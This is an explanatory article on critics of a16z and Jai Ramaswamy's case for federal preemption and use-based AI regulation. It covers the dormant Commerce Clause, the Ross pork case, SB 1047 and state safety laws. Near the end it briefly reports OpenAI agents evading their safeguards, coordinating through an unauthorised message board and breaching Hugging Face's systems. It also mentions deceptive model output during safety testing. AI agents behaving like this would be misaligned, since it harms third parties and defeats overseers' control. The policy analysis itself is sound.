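# Critics of Jai Ramaswamy's and a16z's case for federal preemption and use-based AI regulation

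## What Jai Ramaswamy and a16z argue

Jai Ramaswamy is the chief legal and policy officer of Andreessen Horowitz, the American venture capital firm known as a16z. He argues that Congress should regulate the national AI market and that states should only police harmful uses of AI within their borders. State legislators, attorneys general, AI safety advocates and legal scholars reject that division, though many were responding to the wider campaign against state AI laws and never mention Ramaswamy or a16z.

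Ramaswamy made his career in financial crime and compliance. According to his Andreessen Horowitz biography, he spent over a decade at the Justice Department, where he prosecuted white-collar crime in New York and later ran the section on asset forfeiture and money laundering. He then held senior risk posts at Bank of America and Capital One, and later at the cryptocurrency company cLabs. Andreessen Horowitz hired him in October 2021 as chief regulatory officer of its crypto team (Andreessen Horowitz, 2021), and he now oversees legal, compliance and government affairs for the firm. He holds a Cambridge doctorate in social and political science and calls himself a former historian of political thought, which may explain why he often refers to the 1780s when he argues about software regulation.

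a16z buys stakes in technology companies with money that it raises from outside investors. Reuters put its assets at more than $90 billion in January 2026, when it had just raised another $15 billion. By the breakdown that Garfinkle (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz’s shiny, new $15 billion*, obtained, $6.75 billion of the new money went to a fund for companies past the startup stage, and $1.7 billion each to applications and infrastructure. Smaller sums went to defence technology and to biotechnology and health. In August George and Raghuram (2026), in *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform*, announced that the first of these funds had grown to $8.5 billion. Four of the six trends that they gave as reasons mention AI by name.

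In policy debates, a16z speaks for what it calls Little Tech, meaning startups and small developers, including open-source ones. Not Boring's *a16z*, a profile of the firm, lists OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence among its investments, so the firm has money in some of the largest AI developers as well as in their would-be rivals.

### A job for Congress and a job for the states

Ramaswamy set out the argument most fully in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (September 2, 2025), an essay he wrote with Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) place themselves between two camps in that summer's debate in Washington. One wanted to keep the states out of AI governance altogether because the market is national. The other cited the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government,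 and a few in this camp thought that states had a duty to act if Congress would not. Perault and Ramaswamy would have Congress govern the national market and states go after fraud and other crimes, civil rights violations and consumer deception when someone uses AI to commit them within the state.

What they want from the states is use-based regulation, meaning rules that punish harmful uses of AI and leave the building of models alone. What they want the states to avoid is development regulation, which puts duties on those who build models: to test them, say, or to publish safety plans or report incidents. (a16z had already fought rules of this kind in 2024, in its letters on SB 1047, a California safety bill by the state senator Scott Wiener.)

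Ramaswamy gave the practical reason for drawing the line at model development in Andreessen Horowitz's *Who Regulates AI?*, a recorded conversation with Perault and Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas. Training a large model takes months and a great deal of money and computing power, so companies can't train one version to Kentucky's standard and another to California's. Ramaswamy doubted that even a very large company could do so, though he allowed that it was conceivable. A state that regulates training therefore regulates it for the whole country, even if its legislators don't intend to. Frazier compared AI models to cars, saying that California can set its own speed limits and license its own drivers but should not redesign the engine in everyone else's car. He also objected that people in other states would have to live with California's choice without having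 voted on it. Ramaswamy also thinks American companies could hardly compete with China's AI effort while complying with fifty state laws on model development.

Several state legislators had defended their bills by saying that Congress was doing nothing. Perault and Ramaswamy reply that Congress's inaction doesn't give states the power to fill the gap. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long inferred from this a limit on what states may do, even where Congress has passed no law. This point seems logically right but quite modest. Congress's inaction doesn't reduce a state's power either, so everything depends on how far that power reached to begin with. Perault and Ramaswamy also regard the lack of a federal framework as a drawback and say they have proposed federal measures of their own.

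### Preemption and the dormant Commerce Clause

There are two separate legal routes by which a state AI law could fall, and much of the public argument runs them together.

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. It ordinarily requires an act of Congress or a rule that Congress has authorised. In Andreessen Horowitz's *Preemption, Explained*, the appellate lawyer Allon Kedem distinguishes three kinds. In express preemption, Congress forbids certain state laws outright. In conflict preemption, a state law clashes with a federal one, either because nobody can obey both or because the state law undermines the federal policy. In field preemption, Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state laws.

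Kedem also argues that preemption requires some federal law, but that this law need not cover the same ground as the state law it displaces. His example is Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. It overrides parts of state tort law although it is not itself a tort law. This matters a good deal for a16z's politics because Congress could, in principle, override state rules on AI transparency without enacting any of its own.

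The dormant Commerce Clause is the limit on state laws that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce, and it applies even without a federal statute. Perault and Ramaswamy divide it into three parts.

- **Discrimination.** A state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states. Ramaswamy's example in the conversation with Frazier was a Kentucky that refused to admit pork from elsewhere.
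- **Excessive burden.** A state may not burden interstate commerce in a way that is clearly excessive relative to the local benefits. Lawyers call the test Pike balancing, after *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). The classic case is a state that demands special safety equipment on every truck or train that passes through, so that a haulier must refit at the border or equip the whole fleet to suit one state.
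- **Extraterritoriality.** A state may not regulate conduct that takes place wholly outside its borders. In 2025 a federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, struck down a Minnesota drug-price law that governed sales between manufacturers and wholesalers in other states whenever the drug eventually reached a buyer in Minnesota.

The first part, discrimination, hardly matters here. Perault and Ramaswamy concede that few AI bills treat outsiders worse than locals, and *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*, a short survey of the doctrine by Vanderbilt law student Farlow, finds no discrimination in any of the significant ones. Burden and extraterritoriality are both weaker than the list suggests. The Supreme Court narrowed Pike balancing in 2023, in *National Pork Producers v. Ross*, and some commentators think that extraterritoriality survives only as one factor within that test.

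Perault said in the conversation that the a16z essay relies mainly on Pike balancing, while Frazier prefers extraterritoriality. Perault also pointed out that the problem with extraterritoriality is that, in a connected economy, almost anything a state does will affect commerce elsewhere.

### The charges against three state measures

Perault and Ramaswamy apply these arguments to three measures. California's AB 1018, a bill when they wrote, would have required developers to evaluate whether their systems were likely to produce disparate impacts, meaning worse results for some groups than for others. It would also have required them to submit to outside audits, make detailed disclosures and appoint an employee to oversee compliance. New York's RAISE Act had passed the legislature, but the governor didn't sign it until that December, so the essay describes the Act as it stood before signature.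 It called for a written safety protocol, a detailed description of testing, and safeguards against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Colorado's SB 205 was already law, though the legislature had just postponed its effective date. It imposed similar procedural duties, aimed at "algorithmic discrimination".

They first argue that the costs of these measures outside the state far exceed the benefits inside it. They say that nothing in AB 1018 or SB 205 confines either measure to its own state, so a developer in Washington State who never does business in California could still face liability there. The RAISE Act covered only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, but they argue that a developer elsewhere could come under it as soon as another company used the model for a service in New York. The Act also had a threshold based on what a model cost to train,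 wherever the training took place, and they object that this reaches into other states. They do not give the figure, though it determines how many small developers the Act would cover.

Ramaswamy and a16z argue that compliance takes money and staff, which is hardest on a startup without a general counsel. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law that found small companies' profits fell by 12% and large companies' by less than 5%. They also argue that compliance can affect the product. A small developer that must write assessments of catastrophic harm has less time for the routine safety problems that affect more people, and one that must list risks without counting benefits may hold back something useful. They see almost no benefit in return because, in their view, AB 1018 and the RAISE Act contain only procedures and no provision that strengthens protection against harmful use. A malicious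 developer, they argue, could complete the procedures and carry on.

This claim is about quantities but includes very few. Its only dollar estimate for any of the three measures comes from a California fiscal summary, which put the cost of AB 1018 at possibly hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That estimate covers local government agencies in California, so it doesn't measure the burden on anyone outside the state. The European figures concern a different law in a different industry. Ramaswamy and Perault seem aware of the difficulty, since they write in *The Evidence Gap* (2026) that judges almost never have the data to do this weighing well.

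Their second argument is that small developers cannot avoid the costs. The pork producers in *Ross* could leave California, run a separate production line for it, or pass at least some of the cost on to customers, and the Supreme Court counted those options in the law's favour. Perault and Ramaswamy consider the same options for small AI developers and conclude that none is available.

Leaving the state is hardest for the developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run (the essay's term is "open source"). The developer can forbid use in New York, but people will easily get around the ban. Running a separate New York operation does not work either, because the required disclosures and audits cover the whole model, which has no separate New York portion. Developers cannot raise the price of a free product, and the leading chatbots all have free versions.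 A startup that does charge competes with firms that can cover the expense from other revenue. The authors admit that a judge might treat giving a product away as just a business preference, which the Constitution does not protect.

The argument about open-weight models is the strongest part of the essay because it depends on a technical fact that no drafting by the developer can change. But it partly conflicts with the essay's first charge, that the RAISE Act is paperwork that protects nobody. The essay warns that the Act could stop a developer in Washington State from releasing an open model at all if a plaintiff argued that someone's use of it in New York created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could hardly accept both descriptions in full, because the power to stop an unreasonably dangerous release is a safety benefit, and Pike balancing would have to count it as one.

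### The moratorium and the executive order

The essay appeared between two attempts in Washington to curb state AI laws. The first was a ten-year moratorium (five in a later draft) on enforcing most of those laws, which Senator Ted Cruz put into the 2025 budget bill and tied to federal broadband grants. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025, after Senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned a compromise with Cruz (Axios, 2025). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among its opponents. Microsoft and Meta had made the measure their top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and a16z backed it too, as Perault said in the conversation with Frazier. The second attempt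 was an executive order that President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, on interstate-commerce grounds among others. He also told his advisers to draft a bill that would preempt state laws in conflict with his policy, except those on child safety and on the states' own use of AI. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, a survey of the firm's investments, Tyler Johnston (2026) of the Midas Project, a group critical of a16z, claims that the firm successfully pushed for the order.

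On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's SB 205, though on a different legal theory from Ramaswamy's. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, explains that the department invoked the Equal Protection Clause, alleging that the law made developers discriminate and also let them discriminate to promote diversity. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department did not immediately answer when asked whether the case was part of the work Trump had ordered. Colorado had repealed the law by July, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). In August the department also backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides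 with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). That ban seems closer to the rules on harmful uses that Ramaswamy would leave to the states than to a rule about training models.

Ramaswamy's critics contest his reading of the Constitution, especially whether courts would strike down laws like the RAISE Act under a doctrine that the Supreme Court has been narrowing. They also dispute that regulation should target how AI is used rather than how it is developed. Finally, they object to Congress preempting state laws without setting a federal standard, meaning binding national rules to replace them. That dispute has come to include a16z's political spending through the super PAC Leading the Future.

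## Objections to the constitutional argument

Both sides of the constitutional dispute rely on *National Pork Producers v. Ross*, the 2023 decision in which the Supreme Court narrowed Pike balancing. California won, but the justices disagreed so much about the reasons that a16z can still find some encouragement in the decision.

### The pork case

In November 2018 Californians passed Proposition 12 with nearly 63% of the vote. It bans the sale in California of pork from pigs kept so tightly that they can't lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around, wherever they were raised. California imports nearly all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers in other states, and their trade group sued. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), recounts that the trial court dismissed the suit at the outset for failing to state a valid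 claim. An appeals court and then the Supreme Court affirmed.

The pork producers alleged that compliance would add more than $13 to the cost of a pig, a 9.2% rise, and cost the industry between $290 million and $348 million. Nobody had yet tested those figures. They appear in *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo the law firm Arnold & Porter wrote for the American Innovators Network, an advocacy group.

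The producers first argued extraterritoriality, reading some older cases as an almost automatic ban on any state law whose practical effect is to control commerce outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Gorsuch wrote that many state laws, maybe most, have this effect in a national market.

The producers also argued that Proposition 12 failed Pike balancing. The justices disagreed about whether the alleged burden on interstate commerce was substantial and whether a court could weigh it against the moral and health benefits California claimed.

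| Justices | Was the alleged burden substantial? | Could a court weigh it against the benefits? | Their vote on the suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Dismiss |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes, with caution | Dismiss |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send back to the appeals court |

Proposition 12 survived because five justices thought the suit should fail, though they disagreed about why. Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan reasoned that farmers could adapt their production or stop selling in California, and that the Constitution does not protect a firm's preferred way of operating. Lower courts probably have to follow this reasoning, because in a split decision the narrowest ground supporting the result controls. This puts lower-court judges in an odd position, since the other five justices thought the alleged burden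 was substantial.

Perault and Ramaswamy wrongly write that Chief Justice Roberts and the three justices who joined him "would have invalidated" the California law. Agri-Pulse, a farming news service, quotes Roberts as saying that he would "vacate the judgment and remand the case" so that the appeals court could decide whether the producers had stated a claim under Pike. The American Bar Association describes his opinion the same way. If he had prevailed, the producers would still have needed to win that argument and then prove their figures. Perault and Ramaswamy also hurt their own side by saying that a majority found the burden insufficient, when only four justices did.

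### Whether a patchwork is an injury

*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a 2026 essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, responds to President Trump's executive order, not to a16z. It accuses the order of treating state AI laws as suspect simply because they differ from one another. It argues that the dormant Commerce Clause has never required a single national rule, so a challenger must show that a particular law protects local firms or places a clearly excessive burden on everyone else.

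This objection applies only partly to Ramaswamy. He complains about fifty sets of rules, but the 2025 essay mostly attacks state measures one at a time, which is the right approach. Farlow relies on the patchwork more openly, arguing that state laws taken together could halt AI development and that courts would almost certainly find such a burden excessive. But a court hears a challenge to a single state's law. To justify considering the laws together, Farlow cites *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), in which the Supreme Court asked what would happen if many states passed similar statutes.

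The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh doubt that this part of *Healy* is still good law. In *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, they point out that firms working in several states already comply with scores of inconsistent rules, and that *Ross* leaves little room for a separate test of inconsistency. They were writing about internet regulation, but their argument does not depend on which product is regulated.

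In *Federalism & Algorithms*, Rubenstein argues for letting states regulate AI and treats state laws' effects on other states as a predictable by-product of state autonomy in a national economy. Rubenstein's example is Colorado's SB 205, which Perault and Ramaswamy had said had no territorial limit. According to Rubenstein, the law protected Colorado residents and applied to developers and deployers doing business in the state. If so, it didn't cover developers with no Colorado business, and one of the three examples of overreach in Perault and Ramaswamy's essay mostly fails.

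Rubenstein also notices who tends to bring these cases. The pork producers had repeatedly asked Congress for a uniform national rule and failed to get one, and Gorsuch gave that history as a reason for judges to be careful. Supporters of the AI moratorium lost overwhelmingly in the Senate, so a judge who shares Gorsuch's view has at least as good a reason here. (Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, reads that vote as preserving the states' role, though in an argument about preemption and not about the dormant Commerce Clause.)

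The Harvard comment on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* predicts that judicial deference to state laws will favour states with large economies and a tendency to regulate, because firms can't afford to leave them. Frazier similarly complains that people in other states must live with choices California made without them. Justice Kavanaugh, writing only for himself, raised the same worry in *Ross*, saying that California was trying to impose its moral and policy preferences on the rest of the country. It seems reasonable to ask Congress to fix this, and Congress can, but most of the Court did not think it was a reason to strike down a law.

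### Whether a service can stop at a state line

Early internet cases are the best precedents for the idea that online products cannot respect state borders. In 1997 a federal court struck down a New York law on sexual material online because the judge believed a publisher had no way to keep a page from readers in one state. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is no longer true. Platforms now locate their users, verify identities and switch features on and off by jurisdiction, and AI companies already adjust their products to different privacy laws. The essay cites a 2025 Supreme Court decision upholding Texas's age checks for pornography sites, in which the Court acknowledged how much the internet had changed. That decision supports the argument indirectly, since it was a free-speech case.

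Paul Mezzina described a more direct precedent in a16z's own panel of appellate lawyers, *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*. CNN challenged a California law requiring captions on its online videos. California answered that CNN could detect visitors from California and show captions only to them. The appeals court let the law stand.

A company can tailor its services to each state, but it can't have trained the same model differently for each one, as Ramaswamy pointed out in the conversation with Frazier. This may not help him much in court, because the four justices whose reasoning controls in *Ross* counted withdrawal from California as one of the farmers' options, even though few farmers could afford to lose that market. A company that runs its own chatbot can similarly withdraw from New York by blocking New York addresses.

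a16z's main reply is the Eighth Circuit's 2025 ruling on Minnesota's drug-price law. (Perault and Ramaswamy describe the products as insulin; the Arnold & Porter memo says only drugs.) Minnesota argued that *Ross* had overturned the older cases on extraterritoriality. The judges disagreed, and held that a state may not control the price of a sale that takes place wholly elsewhere, even if its law treats insiders and outsiders alike. So the principle is still alive in at least one federal circuit. But the ruling concerned prices, which the AI laws leave alone, and Arnold & Porter call it uncertain whether such a claim would work against any other kind of regulation.

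Mezzina suggested that the line might depend on where the regulated conduct takes place. California banned the in-state sale of certain pork. If it had instead made it illegal to raise pigs inhumanely in Iowa when the meat later reached California, the farmer's costs might be the same, but the law would directly regulate conduct in Iowa, and he thought it would still raise serious constitutional questions. On this view, a lot depends on how a law is drafted. A state that bars anyone from offering a model to its residents without a published safety protocol is regulating an offer made in the state. Its constitutional case is weaker if it tells developers everywhere how to test any model that might someday reach the state.

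### One disclosure law and two kinds of model

Suppose a state requires the developer of any large model used there to write and publish a safety protocol and describe its tests, which is roughly what the disclosure part of the RAISE Act required as New York's legislature passed it in 2025. One company runs a chatbot on its own servers, and another, in Washington State, posts an open-weight model for anyone to download. Perault and Ramaswamy list five factors a court might consider: excessive costs, reach into other states, harms that aren't financial, disruption to the flow of commerce, and whether the company has any way to limit its costs.

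The two developers are in much the same position on three of these. Each has to produce a similar document, and neither could use anything a16z has published to show that the expense clearly exceeds the benefit. Each may lose staff time that would have gone to routine safety work. (Roberts did take non-financial harms seriously in *Ross*, where the producers said that group housing could make pigs less healthy.) And publishing a document does not hold up traffic the way an unusual rule about truck lengths does. William Jay, another lawyer on a16z's panel, raised one exception. Some of these laws forbid a developer to deploy a model anywhere until it has filed its disclosures with the state, which makes the filing a little like a permit for the national market.

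The answers differ on reach and on the options for limiting costs. The chatbot company is serving people in the state, which the state can ordinarily regulate, and it can stop serving them. Perault and Ramaswamy are right that it can't write a protocol that covers only its New York business, but the reasoning in *Ross* depends on firms having some way to limit the burden, and blocking the state is one. In a memo written for opponents of state AI laws, Arnold & Porter conceded that a Pike claim is "relatively unlikely to succeed" where a company can separate its markets by geofencing, which means blocking or altering a service according to the user's location.

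According to Arnold & Porter's memo, the best remaining Pike claims are against laws that a company can't avoid by leaving the state or separating its production, and whose cost it can't pass on to customers. An open-weight developer that has done nothing in New York could plausibly argue that its case meets all of these conditions. Arnold & Porter still considers the outcome unclear. The firm shares the doubt raised in the essay about whether courts will protect free products, and adds that a developer might have to prove that advertising or a proprietary licence would not work instead.

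Another objection is that a burden a developer can't escape may still be light. If a law only requires a published document, the developer can write one and keep releasing its model in all fifty states. a16z's case becomes strong when a state can block the release, which is why the essay relies on the RAISE Act's language about unreasonable risk. Even then, a legislature could remove much of the difficulty by protecting developers who make reasonable efforts to keep a model out of the state. Goldsmith and Volokh assume such a defence when they argue that states may regulate online content. A licence forbidding use in New York might be enough, however many people ignored it.

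### SB 1047 and the option of leaving

a16z has not always said that leaving a state is useless. a16z (2024), a letter to Scott Wiener that Ramaswamy signed on August 2, 2024, made an early version of the Pike argument against SB 1047, with burdens that were "tremendous" and benefits that were "essentially nil". It then turned to geography. Wiener had maintained that the bill bound anyone doing business in California, so that moving away would not help. Ramaswamy replied that the bill mentioned no connection to California whatever, that courts presume a state's law stops at its border, and that developers could therefore avoid the bill by moving out of state.

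In their 2025 essay, Ramaswamy and Perault drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of silence in AB 1018. They thought the bill could bind a developer in Washington State, and added that companies could not escape these laws by leaving a state.

Some of the contrast comes from differences between the bills. The RAISE Act expressly covered models deployed in New York, so moving a company's offices to Texas would not have taken its models out of the Act. The point about open weights also concerns where other people use a model and has little to do with where its developer lives. Neither point explains the two readings of a statute that says nothing about territory. Allon Kedem, the third lawyer on a16z's panel, gave a reason to prefer the earlier reading: to avoid a constitutional problem, courts may read a generally worded law as covering only conduct inside the state. If a court read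 AB 1018 this way, the law would not apply to the Washington developer but would remain in force for everyone in California.

### What a challenger could prove

In April 2026 Ramaswamy and Perault returned to Pike balancing and conceded that judges have almost nothing to guide them in applying it. They ask how far a law's costs must exceed its benefits before the excess is clear. They suggest that a law costing $2 for every $1 of benefit might pass, but they don't know whether $3 or $4 would be too much. They also don't know how a judge should compare economic fragmentation with cybersecurity, which they call apples and oranges.

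This weakens the earlier essay, at least as a prediction about courts. The challenger has to show that the burden is clearly excessive, and loses if the record is empty. Ramaswamy and Perault accept that costly laws they regard as unconstitutional may survive for this reason. They also worry that courts will strike down good laws for lack of evidence, but that seems much less likely because the challenger bears the burden of proof. These laws may still cost more than they are worth. In 2025, though, Ramaswamy and Perault presented this as something a court could find, and by their own later account a court would usually be unable to.

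The difficulty of comparing different kinds of costs and benefits is a particular problem for a16z because of Justice Barrett. In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross, four justices would have let the producers' Pike claim continue, and Barrett agreed with them that the burden was substantial, so hers looks like the easiest fifth vote for a16z to win. But she voted against the producers because she thought a court couldn't compare the costs and benefits involved, and Ramaswamy and Perault have now said something very similar about AI laws.

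Challengers can win with the right evidence. Mezzina's example was an Iowa ban on 65-foot trailers, which were standard in the rest of the Midwest. Iowa said the ban made its roads safer, but the Supreme Court examined this claim and rejected it because the longer trailers were no more dangerous than the 55-foot ones Iowa allowed. An equivalent for AI would be proof that published safety protocols don't reduce accidents or misuse, but the 2025 essay says only that any correlation is unclear.

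Ramaswamy and Perault propose ways to build a better record. States would attach estimates of costs and benefits to each AI bill and review the results every six to twelve months after enactment. Companies could report their compliance costs anonymously to the Commerce Department. The White House office that reviews federal regulations would analyse state laws that the attorney general or the commerce secretary identified as burdensome, and the government would present the findings to judges. The estimates attached to bills seem useful to both sides. The federal analyses are harder to trust, because the attorney general, who would help choose the laws to study, would also run the task force that sues over them, and the anonymous figures would come from companies with an incentive to report high costs.

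### The Colorado lawsuit

According to Farlow, nobody had asked a court to rule on a state AI law under the dormant Commerce Clause as late as November 2025. In early April 2026, xAI sued in federal court over Colorado's SB 205, and Ramaswamy and Perault note that its claims included one under the dormant Commerce Clause. When the Justice Department joined the suit later that month, it announced only the equal protection ground, although Trump's order had named interstate commerce, which may be a small sign that the department thought this theory was weaker.

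Colorado later repealed the law, which would normally end a suit like this because the judge has nothing left to strike down. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a dormant Commerce Clause challenge to a state AI law.

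## Objections to regulating only the use of AI

Even if courts let states regulate how companies build AI models, doing so might be a bad idea. Ramaswamy argued this with Scott Wiener in the summer of 2024, while Wiener's bill SB 1047 was moving through the California legislature.

SB 1047 applied to models that took more than $100 million and at least 10^26 computing operations to train. Before releasing such a model, its developer would have had to test whether it could cause catastrophic harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or shut down the electric grid, and take reasonable steps against any danger the tests revealed. The bill would also have required a written safety protocol, an outside auditor and a way to shut the model down in an emergency. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, as Fortune (2024) reported, and a16z and the startup incubator Y Combinator campaigned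 against it.

### The letters about SB 1047

On July 1 Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, told the two firms that they were misleading startup founders. Ramaswamy signed a16z's reply on August 2. (They also disagreed about whether a developer could escape the bill by leaving California.)

Wiener said the bill did not affect startups and that he had added the $100 million requirement to exclude them. Ramaswamy called that figure "largely meaningless" because even early-stage AI startups routinely had higher training costs, and he noted that several companies in a16z's portfolio had raised well over $100 million. To show that well-funded startups have little left for lawyers, he cited an article about OpenAI possibly losing $5 billion in a year. But the bill counted only the cost of training one model, while investors' money also pays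 for salaries, research and other expenses. A startup that can spend $100 million on a single model is also not much like the companies without a general counsel that a16z usually defends.

Ramaswamy had a better argument about companies that modify other people's models. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further, created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, far more than a small company could afford. But he found no threshold in the text for other modifications, so a startup that altered a large open-weight model might have had to comply. Nine days later Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, assured Representative Zoe Lofgren that the bill covered only derivatives that someone had overhauled at significant expense.

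Wiener pointed out that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law, whatever the model's size. He said the bill's own liability was much narrower, because only the attorney general could sue, and only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. Ramaswamy replied that tort law is more limited than this suggests, because software contracts usually prevent customers from suing over purely financial losses. That is true, but the victims of an engineered pathogen would have signed no contract, and their losses would not be purely financial. He had a stronger case that the bill created new liability. Penalties ran to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, and the attorney general could ask a court to order the shutdown or deletion of a model that other businesses might be relying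 on.

The angriest argument was about perjury. Developers had to certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury, and Y Combinator had claimed they could go to jail just for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener called this a scare tactic, since perjury requires a deliberate lie and a wrong prediction is not one. Ramaswamy answered that California's standard is "willfulness", which requires a person to act willingly and know the relevant facts. This does little to support his case, because a developer who honestly misjudges a risk does not know that the assessment is false. His more practical point, which seems quite likely to be right, was that frightened companies would have their lawyers list every conceivable risk, making the certificates useless.

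Wiener and Ramaswamy also disagreed about open-weight models. Wiener said he had amended the bill so that the shutdown duty ended once a model left its developer's possession. Ramaswamy read the text as exempting only modified copies, not the original model. If Ramaswamy was right, the bill needed a correction that Wiener had already agreed to in principle.

a16z's earlier statements were harder to defend. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, criticises the firm for claiming that developers would have to prove that their models could not possibly be used for certain hazards. The bill asked for "reasonable assurance", and said expressly that this did not mean certainty. Ramaswamy quoted that definition accurately in August and complained that it was vague, which is a fairer objection.

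Wiener mainly complained that neither firm had offered "a realistic alternative" for reducing the risk of a catastrophe, though he had asked both for detailed proposals. Ramaswamy replied that the bill was unnecessary because federal law already makes it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. He also wrote that regulation should minimise bad outcomes without restricting innovation, and he promised to work constructively with Wiener. He proposed no new measure against catastrophic risk, so his alternative was essentially existing criminal law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

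### The case for punishing conduct

a16z's preference for use-based regulation does not depend on the drafting of SB 1047. A model that helps one person commit fraud may help millions of others do their jobs, and only the first has done anything wrong. A law against fraud applies whatever tool the fraudster used. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that such laws also last longer than rules about technology. They mention a 1998 child safety law that lists fax as a way for parents to give consent, and they note that New York had to amend the RAISE Act within months of its introduction to deal with distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

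In his 2024 letter, Ramaswamy also credits much of the success of American software companies to the freedom they have had to research, build and publish with little regulation until a product reaches the public. Even strict product liability, under which a company can owe damages without being careless, begins only when the company sells or distributes a product.

a16z also doubts that procedures make anyone safer. The 2024 letter points out that auditors have no agreed benchmarks for AI safety. It also cites accounting research in which extra disclosures, beyond a certain level, went along with worse decisions by financial analysts. This is reasonable evidence that paperwork can do harm, though financial analysts were reading about companies and not about dangerous capabilities.

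Wiener answered that the large labs had already promised the White House to do the testing. If they were going to test anyway, requiring it burdens them little but also achieves little. The law becomes valuable when a lab breaks its promise, which Wiener thought might happen under new leadership or competitive pressure. Ramaswamy did not address this possibility in his reply, and neither estimated how likely it was.

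Finally, a16z argues that procedural requirements favour large firms. The study of Europe's privacy law supports this for laws that apply to companies of every size, but it is much weaker evidence about a law that exempts small companies, such as the one Wiener was trying to write.

### Harms that punishment comes too late for

Wiener, like most AI safety advocates, objected to regulating only the use of AI, but he did not oppose use-based rules themselves. He told Lofgren that he supported other California bills on discrimination, deepfakes and misinformation.

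Some harms are too large or too fast for punishment afterwards to be much use. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047, made this argument in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office. He called the veto a dangerous gamble because catastrophic threats from AI may materialise quickly. Calvin was answering Newsom, not a16z, but his argument also applies to the criminal statutes that Ramaswamy cited. Those statutes prevent attacks mainly through deterrence, which is unlikely to work on an attacker who expects to die or who lives in a country that won't extradite suspects.

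a16z could fairly reply that a safety protocol will not deter that attacker either. But the developer has a known address and may be able to make its model refuse the request, so it matters a good deal whether testing leads to better refusals. With an open-weight model this is harder, since a user can try to remove the safeguards after downloading it.

Use-based rules also assume that somebody misused the model. But *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives as its main example an incident in which OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got around their safeguards, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Criminal laws against hacking generally require intent, and it is unclear who had it here. A use-based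 law could still hold OpenAI responsible as the company operating the agents, but only after the break-in.

The disagreement is sharpest about models that nobody outside the lab has used. Ramaswamy objected to Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 partly because it bound developers who never sold or published their models. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, deliberately covers models before release, when there is no victim or harmful use to punish. According to *What They Are Saying*, from Wiener's office, large developers must publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations in redacted form and report critical incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. They must also report when a model's deceptive output during testing misrepresents how well its safeguards work, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

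This gap in use-based regulation now affects some of the most capable systems. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models by November and already uses the strongest of them internally.

SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047. It creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause, so several of Ramaswamy's 2024 complaints do not apply. It is also easier to criticize as merely procedural, since most of it concerns what companies must disclose. New York built on it in the RAISE Act. Illinois went further in 2026 with Representative Daniel Didech's SB 315, the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors.

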